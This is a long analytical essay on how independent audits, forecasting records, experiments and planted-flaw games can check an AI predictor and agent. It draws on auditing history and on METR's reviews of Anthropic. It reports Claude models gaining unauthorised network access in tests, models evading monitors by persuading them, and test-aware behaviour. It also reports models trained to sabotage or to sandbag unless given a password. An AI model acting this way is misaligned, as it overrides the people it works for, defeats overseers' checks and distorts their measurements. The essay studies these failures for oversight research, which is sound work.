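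Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no significant link between these corrections and fees for internal auditing or for designing financial systems, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer corrections. This may be because auditors learn things about a company from tax work that help them audit it. But careful companies may also buy more tax advice, and a correction only appears in the data if somebody found the mistake.

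Separation can therefore mean losing expertise. In April 2023, the accounting firm EY abandoned a plan to split off most of its consulting business after its American partners couldn't agree on how many tax specialists the audit side should keep. The institute would also lose expertise if it barred everybody who had worked with the predictor from reviewing it, since those people probably know its weaknesses best. They could still explain the system to an outside reviewer and suggest tests, as long as somebody else makes the decision.

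The case for separating auditing from other services is much stronger when the auditor would have to judge its own product, as with the Raptors and the laboratory agent. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that every other service corrupts an audit.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in this programme at Boeing.

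The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing nevertheless kept assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2013 its staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because regulators might demand more certification work and pilot training for a new function. An employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with this approach. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

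During development, Boeing also increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from up to 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5. In March 2016 the FAA, unaware of this change, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, published in October 2019, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

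Boeing's delegated employees lacked independence of interest, since the company they were checking also controlled their careers. The FAA's own staff were outsiders, but they lacked independence of information because Boeing decided how to describe the system to them. The safety analysis lacked independence of method because it used the same assumption about pilots' reactions as the design, so the assumption that made MCAS seem like a good idea also made it look safe.

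Congress kept delegation after the crashes, partly because the FAA has too few engineers to do all the work itself. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people who do the delegated work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their systems. The institute could similarly let its engineers run most tests on the agent while the committee chooses the testers and gets the raw results.

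### Who audits the auditor

Auditors also need to be checked, which could lead to an infinite regress. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board, and Congress oversees the SEC. No one proves that the people at the top are reliable. Instead, the system relies on making mistakes easier to find and the consequences worse for whoever makes them.

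Inspectors choose a sample of audits and examine the auditors' evidence, so they don't need to repeat every audit. In 46% of the audits that the board inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. These rates are high for a profession that sells assurance, though the share among all audits is probably lower because the board deliberately inspects risky ones.

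The prospect of inspection seems to help. Some countries used to keep the board's inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors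 more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

An inspection can fail if the people being inspected know in advance what will be checked. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect, and used them to improve their paperwork. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Training a predictor on the file meant to test it creates the same problem.

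Liability makes a false certificate expensive. Suppose a premature approval would save the institute €100,000 and there is a 5% chance of anyone discovering the problem. The penalty must exceed €2 million to make approval unprofitable on average. Andersen lost nearly all its business after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. But a penalty can't influence a predictor that has no goals and owns nothing, so liability only works if it falls on the people who choose to rely on the predictor's rating.

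Rotating auditors brings in someone who has no earlier judgement to defend. The European Union generally requires large companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow extensions. A new firm knows less about the client at first. Swapping one copy of a predictor for another loses no expertise, but it doesn't bring in a fresh judgement either.

Disclosure and public standards let outsiders check auditors' work. American companies have to publish what they pay their auditors for audits and other services, which is why researchers could study the effect of consulting fees. Because accounting standards are public, readers can find out what a clean audit opinion is supposed to mean, and outsiders can show that an auditor broke the rules. A certificate based on a predictor's rating would need similar standards and disclosures, including the question the predictor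 was asked, its version and the evidence from other sources.

### AI developers that use their own models as checkers

AI companies already use their models to help check those same models. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped its engineers debug the model's training and diagnose its test results. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards) that staff had used the model to fix the software for its own evaluations, sometimes under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence measurements of its own abilities. It didn't consider the risk significant at the time, partly because it judged the model to be well aligned. That reason is somewhat circular, because the judgement rests partly on evaluations.

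Wiblin's question about Claude Mythos concerns the same conflict. He told 80,000 Hours listeners that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had tried other models as monitors but preferred Mythos because it was smarter. Bengio said that a small monitor costs little to run, but a more capable agent may find a way around it. He said a full-scale language model is harder to outwit, but its training has made it an agent too, so it might be like a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. The Scientist AI is supposed to be a capable monitor that nobody can corrupt. This would restore independence of interest, but its independence of method and information would depend on how much its training differed from the agent's.

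Using a model as a checker is practical because nobody could read all the transcripts (records of what a model did) by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

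Anthropic found three of the incidents after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and then found the fourth incident. The company next scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

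The larger scan found all four, which is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that misses half of such incidents would still do that about 6% of the time. These four may also be easier to recognise than a new type of incident, because they all came from evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts only because it had to prepare them for METR, so METR's involvement was useful even before it read them.

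Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review might find contradictions or weak arguments, which readers can check. Claude's agreement that the risk is low would be much weaker evidence, for the same reason as the predictor's 0.97. Researchers have measured self-preference in some models, so it would be useful to also include a review by another company's model.

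### What METR could see

METR has reviewed several of these reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Claude models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Two other Anthropic researchers wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. METR saw unredacted drafts and got further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review changed as a result. Such changes can improve the final report, but they make it harder for readers to see what the reviewer first objected to.

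METR later dealt with this by publishing two versions of a review. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Independence of information mattered here because METR agreed on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

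The October 2026 review was much less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

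METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. It thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and it thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

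To put this criticism in terms of likelihood ratios, suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a report of low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. The report would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still think the report did little to establish it.

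*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic had used a benchmark to estimate how well its models could evade its internal monitoring. METR found the benchmark inadequate because it left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and later incidents had involved such tactics. Several of the report's arguments treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there isn't any, so all of them become weaker if models are better at avoiding detection than Anthropic thinks.

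The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, showing worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After seeing them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker, and some risks to safety research higher, than the public version suggested. Someone who had read only the public version couldn't have reached this judgement. METR recommended publishing four of the withheld items and testing the whole monitoring system by trying to get past it.

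### More access, and more that readers can't see

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. According to 春夏冬, six METR staff now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with a few exceptions such as customer data and the design of its models. Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can still remove certain types of confidential information and makes the final decision on what counts. METR can disclose how much access it had.

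The first results came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

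METR gained independence of information, but readers have to trust it more because they can't check how it interpreted the evidence. This may be unavoidable if the evidence really is dangerous or commercially sensitive. A second evaluator with the same access could provide some protection, and Anthropic says it eventually wants several.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has only about 35 employees, and by its own account some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It accepts free use of AI developers' models, though not cash for its work, and some of its funding comes indirectly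 from a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suggests that an accounting firm should publicly review METR for conflicts of interest.

Most of these are reasonable objections to calling METR a regulator. They are weaker as objections to its findings, since METR has repeatedly published criticism that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. Still, a good record so far doesn't protect against later pressure, and a review by accountants would be cheap. Even real bank examiners can get too close to a bank. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks where they worked.

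### Proposals for independent AI audits

Several proposals would make outside checks more regular. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they should be able to detect deliberate deception by the company.

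Payment is still a problem. Anthropic has argued that the money for evaluations should eventually come from the government or from a fund with several contributors, which would be closer to the arrangement in Gujarat. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took another approach and assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them and can notice when a company's practices are unusually weak.

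An auditor could follow rules about financial and personal ties and still use the institute's own predictor to read the agent's logs. The committee should therefore ask auditors which models they used as well as who pays them.

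## Which independent anchors could break the loop

An independent anchor is evidence about a predictor whose result doesn't depend on the predictor being right. A chemist who mixes two wastes in a flask provides one. An auditor who reads the agent's logs with the institute's own predictor doesn't, even if the auditor has no ties to the institute. A good anchor meets four conditions:

- Its result doesn't pass through the predictor.
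- A faulty predictor would probably fail it.
- It covers the claim that people want to certify.
- Nobody has selected or tuned the predictor on it.

The engineers' spreadsheet of 200 mixtures wasn't an anchor, because the predictor filled in both columns. A test on 200 mixtures of salt and water would have real outcomes, but a predictor that knew almost no chemistry could pass it. Similarly, a good record of predicting the weather is weak evidence that a predictor is right about acids. A test also loses much of its value once the engineers use it to choose between predictors. If 20 faulty predictors each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers would then pick a faulty predictor.

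People easily overlook how often a faulty system would pass. *CleanScore* (2026) measures this for audits that check whether a model scores higher on the published wording of test questions than on other wordings, which would suggest that it had seen the questions before. The method adds an advantage of known size to the results and counts how often the audit detects it. With 100 original questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected one of twenty points only 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't seen the questions.

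### Forecasts that events settle

Suppose the predictor gives probabilities for 500 events in the coming month, such as late deliveries and broken instruments, and the committee locks the list away. At the end of the month, anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. Nobody could have tuned the predictor on outcomes that didn't exist yet. The outcomes also don't depend on the predictor, unless its forecasts influence them.

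AI systems have recently become about as good as very good human forecasters in forecasting contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, people still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

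Another contest, ForecastBench, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates the rest from databases. According to Epoch AI, perfect forecasts score 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered newer questions.

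Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites a leaderboard on which superforecasters beat the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers could make several attempts, which raises the same problem as choosing the best of 20 predictors. Both points are fair, though the company has an interest in the answer.

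A more serious problem for certification is that entrants see the market's price when they answer a market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than that price, and that none had clearly beaten it. A program that only copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them. To measure how well the predictor forecasts on its own, the committee should hide other people's forecasts from it.

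Tests on past events are quicker, but the answers can leak. *AI forecasting in 2026* examines one claim, based on past events, that an AI system matched superforecasters. The system had a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111 (lower is better), but some of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. The same system's test on future events covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

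A low Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), 28.5% of the events in the final test happened, so always answering 28.5% would have scored about 0.204. A model trained with the Brier score as its reward got 0.165. The model had learned something, but it beat that baseline by only about 0.039, less than half its margin over always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

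This matters even more for accidents. If one in 1,000 waste transfers produces gas, a predictor that gives every transfer a probability of 0.001 has an average penalty of only about 0.001, even though it doesn't distinguish dangerous transfers from safe ones. The committee would therefore have to score the dangerous transfers separately. The institute's engineers could build a forecasting record within months, and it would be good evidence about the everyday questions it covers, but it would provide little evidence about the acid reaction.

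### Withheld data and new experiments

For claims about chemistry, a new experiment is usually the best anchor. The predictor commits to an answer, and then a chemist mixes a few drops of the chemicals to check it. A lot depends on who chooses the mixtures, because a predictor that has never learned the acid reaction will get it wrong, but only a test that includes that reaction will reveal the error.

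Suppose 2% of the possible mixtures involve this reaction. A random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the engineers instead used the predictor to choose the 200 most informative experiments, the sample might include none, because the predictor already gives these mixtures a confident answer. The test would then miss the same reaction the predictor misses, even though every result came from a real experiment.

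Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scientist AI could generate stress tests for an agent during its training and flag dangerous edge cases. This seems worth doing because it could find many faults that people would miss, but passing those tests isn't enough to certify the agent. The committee should also draw some tests from accident records and chemists' experience, and choose others at random.

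Random tests can mislead too, because a model's failure rate on random designs may differ greatly from its failure rate on the designs it chooses. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) demonstrates this with two closely matched models that had almost the same failure rates in a random audit, 24.7% and 25.2%. When the experimenters used them to pick the best designs, one never failed and the other always did. This can happen because a search favours designs that the model overrates, while errors that make good designs look bad may do little harm.

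The study also found that a random audit can be too strict. When a model picks one design out of 100, misjudging any of the 100 could lead it to a bad pick. To guarantee that at most 1% of picks fail, a random audit would therefore have to show that the model misjudges at most one design in 10,000. Yet one cautious model misjudged 4.8% of designs and never failed in use.

The remedy is to test the system the way people will use it. If the engineers plan to search 1,000 waste rules for the one with the lowest predicted harm, a chemist should test the winners of many such searches. If about 300 winners all pass, that would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of winners would fail.

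Withheld data are cheaper than new experiments and work well if they stay withheld. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* split 8,041 questions about news events into 7,076 for training and 965 for the final evaluation. An institute could do the same with old laboratory records, but it would have to check the training data for near-copies, such as a published article about the same accident.

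### How many clean trials a low risk requires

The figure of 300 comes from the chance of n trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a system fails with probability p in each trial. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n clean trials, the committee can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million clean trials. If one of the n trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

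The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that nobody changes the system during the trials. Three million nights in which the robots only move empty containers wouldn't support any claim about waste. If the engineers install a new version of the agent after two million trials, they can't simply add its trials to the old ones.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if you start with no view about a system's failure rate (more exactly, a flat prior) and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is only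 one half.

More generally, after t years without a failure, the chance of s further years without one is t/(t + s). To have a 99.99% chance of a year without a serious injury, the institute would need 9,999 years of clean operation. Someone who already has good reason to think the agent is safe needs fewer years, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier reason, which the committee has to examine. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record on earlier products, could fill such a large gap.

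Testing is much better at exposing common faults than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems do for them. If a quarter of the projects would fail such a check, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. Auditors can reduce these numbers by concentrating on the riskiest projects, if they can recognise them.

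### Trials in a confined setting

Before the agent runs a real laboratory, the institute could let it run a copy of the laboratory with coloured water in the containers. If the robots pour the container labelled "nitric acid" into the one labelled "acetone", nobody gets hurt, and any chemist watching will know what would have happened with the real chemicals. The result doesn't depend on the predictor, and the trial tests the agent's actual behaviour, including faults that nobody thought to ask the predictor about.

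A software simulation is cheaper, but somebody has to program what happens when two wastes mix. If the engineers use the predictor's world model for this, the simulated acid and acetone will mix harmlessly, and the agent will have a perfect record every night. The same thing can happen if the predictor writes the code that scores the trials, because the code may count only the hazards on the predictor's list and miss any other accidents.

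Confined trials also miss events that nobody stages, such as a power cut halfway through a transfer, and more capable agents may notice they are in a trial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also tested whether the models could distinguish such scenarios from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests.

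This worry applies to assessments that companies already rely on. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Bad results also need careful interpretation. Anthropic warns that the failure rates from its simulated audits are rough estimates, because it searched for scenarios in which models fail.

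A scheduler for laboratory robots probably wouldn't recognise a trial or have any reason to behave differently in one, so a few hundred nights of trials with coloured water would be strong evidence about its common mistakes. The same trials would be much weaker evidence about an agent capable enough to take its testers into account when planning.

### What people and interpretability tools can find

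A chemist who reads the waste rule will object to it within seconds, so human examination is an excellent anchor when the design is short and the hazard is familiar. It becomes less reliable as designs grow too long to read and people ask an AI system for a summary instead.

If the predictor writes the summary, the check can become circular again. The summary might say that combining half-empty containers frees 30 places a week and that the wastes are all liquids approved for the same store. Both statements could be true, and a busy reader could check them without considering that the mixed wastes might give off gas. She would do better with the raw rule and a list of which wastes go into which container.

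Interpretability tools examine a network's internal calculations instead of its answers, so they could help find knowledge that the answers don't reflect. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the network that appears when it processes pairs of chemicals that react violently. If the pattern also appears for nitric acid and acetone, but the predictor rates the mixture as safe, then the answer doesn't reflect information the network contains. If the pattern doesn't appear, the network may never have learned the reaction, or the tool may have missed it.

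The researchers need to calibrate the tool on mixtures that chemists have already tested. They also need to know who or what labeled the patterns in the network. A network has too many patterns for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model. If the institute's predictor provides the labels, it may misinterpret a pattern and give it a harmless name.

### Audits with planted flaws

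Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that human researchers may not have time to audit every AI model, and that nobody knows whether an audit has found everything. Planting a flaw helps with the second problem. One team trains a flaw into a model, another team searches for it without knowing what it is, and the result measures how good the search was.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher, given two hours to identify the saboteurs, classified all five models correctly. But the team hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging the company.

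On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three. It had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts in one report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. This supports giving the committee some raw evidence as well as a summary, even if the system writing the summary isn't deceptive.

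*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors looked for models that hide their abilities during tests. One team trained two of five models to do badly unless the question contained a password, and gave some of the models odd habits as a distraction. The other team, of three or four people, spent 160 hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

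One method from that game may help the institute distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge in the predictor. The underperforming models showed their full ability after training on a single correct answer. If training the predictor on one example of a dangerous mixture greatly improves its answers about many unrelated reactions, it probably had that knowledge already. But some of the harmless models also improved after this training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had hidden knowledge.

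Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditors on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

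Tools that looked inside the models did less well. They helped with some of the easier models, but on average made the auditor slightly worse on those with the strongest training against confession. One tool that was meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models started admitting to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor could have good evidence in front of it and fail to form the right hypothesis. (Human teams have done better in at least one game. They mention an earlier one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.)

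A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. Auditors succeeded much more often with models whose text discussed the bias (the correlation was 0.79). If a natural flaw is never discussed in a model's text, the success rate on models whose text does discuss their flaws will overstate the chance of finding it.

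The committee could turn such results into a likelihood ratio. Suppose an audit finds 58% of planted flaws and wrongly accuses 10% of sound predictors. The probability of a clean result is then 0.90 for a sound predictor and 0.42 for a flawed one, a ratio of about 2.1. If the committee started with a probability of 0.5 that the predictor is sound, a clean result would raise it to 0.68. If the audit finds only 22% of flaws, the ratio is about 1.15 and the probability rises to 0.54.

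The games above used planted behaviours, while the institute's main problem is a gap in knowledge. Its engineers could give the chemists a week to find the gap in one of the deliberately flawed predictors described earlier. If the chemists couldn't find it, their failure to find a gap in the real predictor wouldn't be very reassuring.

### A second predictor

A second predictor can answer almost any question the first can, including ones that nobody can test, so it covers more than lab experiments and forecasting contests can. But it may have the same blind spots as the first, which the studies of shared errors described earlier found to be common.

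*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate the chance that an outside auditor will find and report a fault that a company has missed. If the auditor's AI comes from the same model family as the company's, the chance is 8.9% for three of the four types of fault considered and 90% for the fourth. These figures are based on assumed catch rates, not measurements, but they illustrate how little a separate firm may add if it uses an AI from the same family.

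To be a useful anchor, the second predictor should have different builders, data and methods from the first. A program that calculates the energy released by chemical reactions would be a better anchor for the institute's predictor than another system trained on the same articles. It couldn't answer questions about staff rotas, but it might detect the acid reaction without being trained on articles about it.

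If the two predictors disagree about a mixture, a chemist knows to test it, as with the two lines of descent described earlier. If they agree, the committee has to check how often they have both been wrong about the same mixture when the result was known. The second predictor therefore needs outside tests too, and it is most useful for deciding which mixtures to test.

### From checkable questions to agents nobody has tested

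These anchors are strongest where people can see the outcome. The most ambitious use of the Scientist AI is to help find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. People can't test such an agent before it exists, and testing it afterward could be dangerous. They would have to judge the predictor's answers about the agent's safety by its accuracy on questions they can check.

Bengio and colleagues give some good reasons to expect accuracy on questions that can be checked to carry over to questions that can't. The predictor has the same training objective for both. A compound's toxicity, for example, can explain laboratory results, accident statistics and warnings in several languages, so the predictor should learn a single concept of toxicity that fits all of them. Their design also assumes that the same causes operate in past and future events. And if training has worked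 as planned, the predictor has no goal that would make it accurate only where somebody can check.

Researchers could test some of these premises. They could ask the predictor about both "X is true" and "somebody claimed X", or ask the same question in different languages, and check whether the answers are consistent. Such tests would reveal some misunderstandings, though a predictor can be consistent and still be wrong.

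However, the accuracy argument covers only typical questions and does not show whether P_n is right. Bengio and colleagues themselves compare rare cases of overconfidence to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, predicted the motion of the planets extremely well for two centuries, but for an object at 90% of the speed of light it gives less than a third of the correct kinetic energy.

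Agents pose a further difficulty, because trials of weaker versions may not show whether a stronger one is safe. Suppose one theory is that a new type of agent is safe, and another is that it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to avoid human control. Both predict perfect behaviour from every version too weak to do that. If the predictor gives these theories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then 10,000 clean trials of weaker agents will leave those probabilities unchanged, because both theories make the results equally likely. The predictor could be right about every trial without having learned which theory is true. Other evidence, such as the agent's training or its internal calculations, might distinguish them.

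Researchers could at least measure how accuracy falls as questions move further from the training data. They could train a predictor only on information about agents released before 2025, ask it how later and more capable agents behaved, and compare its answers with the records. If its average error were 2% for agents one generation ahead, 5% for two and 15% for three, nobody should rely on it for agents five generations ahead. If the error stayed at 2% for all three, that would be evidence in its favour. This test meets all four conditions for small steps, as long as nobody adjusts the predictor after seeing the results.

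The last step would still be an extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues ask whether there is a research path with strong assurances at each step, and nobody knows yet. A predictor's record on checkable questions can support a cautious step to a slightly more capable agent in a confined setting. It gives much weaker support for an agent with an ability that no tested agent has had, especially if that ability is deceiving the people who run the tests.

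### Matching claims to anchors

Formal proofs and inspection of the training process can support some of the claims the institute's committee has to consider. All the anchors work better if the people who run them don't benefit from approval.

| Claim | Anchors that could support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's forecasts of routine laboratory events are well calibrated | Forecasts locked away before the events | Rare accidents, which hardly affect the average score |
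| The predictor recognises dangerous pairs of wastes | New experiments on pairs chosen by chemists and at random | Pairs and conditions that nobody has tried |
| At most 1% of the waste rules it ranks best are dangerous | Experiments on the winners of about 300 searches, with no failures | Rules for wastes that weren't in those searches |
| The robots never combine containers on the agent's orders | A formal proof about the fixed code that passes orders to the robots | Every accident that has another cause |
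| The agent rarely makes serious mistakes on ordinary nights | Trials with coloured water, judged by a chemist | Emergencies that nobody staged |
| The predictor isn't hiding what it knows | Inspection of its training, plus audits by people who have found similar planted flaws | Flaws that are harder to find than the planted ones |
| The chance of a serious injury is below 1 in 10,000 per year | No single anchor; physical limits on the robots, accident records from other laboratories and experiments on each known hazard could together support it | Hazards that nobody has listed, and failures with a shared cause |
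| A far more capable successor would be safe | None so far; tests on slightly more capable agents give partial support | Whether its behaviour changes once it has abilities that no tested agent had |
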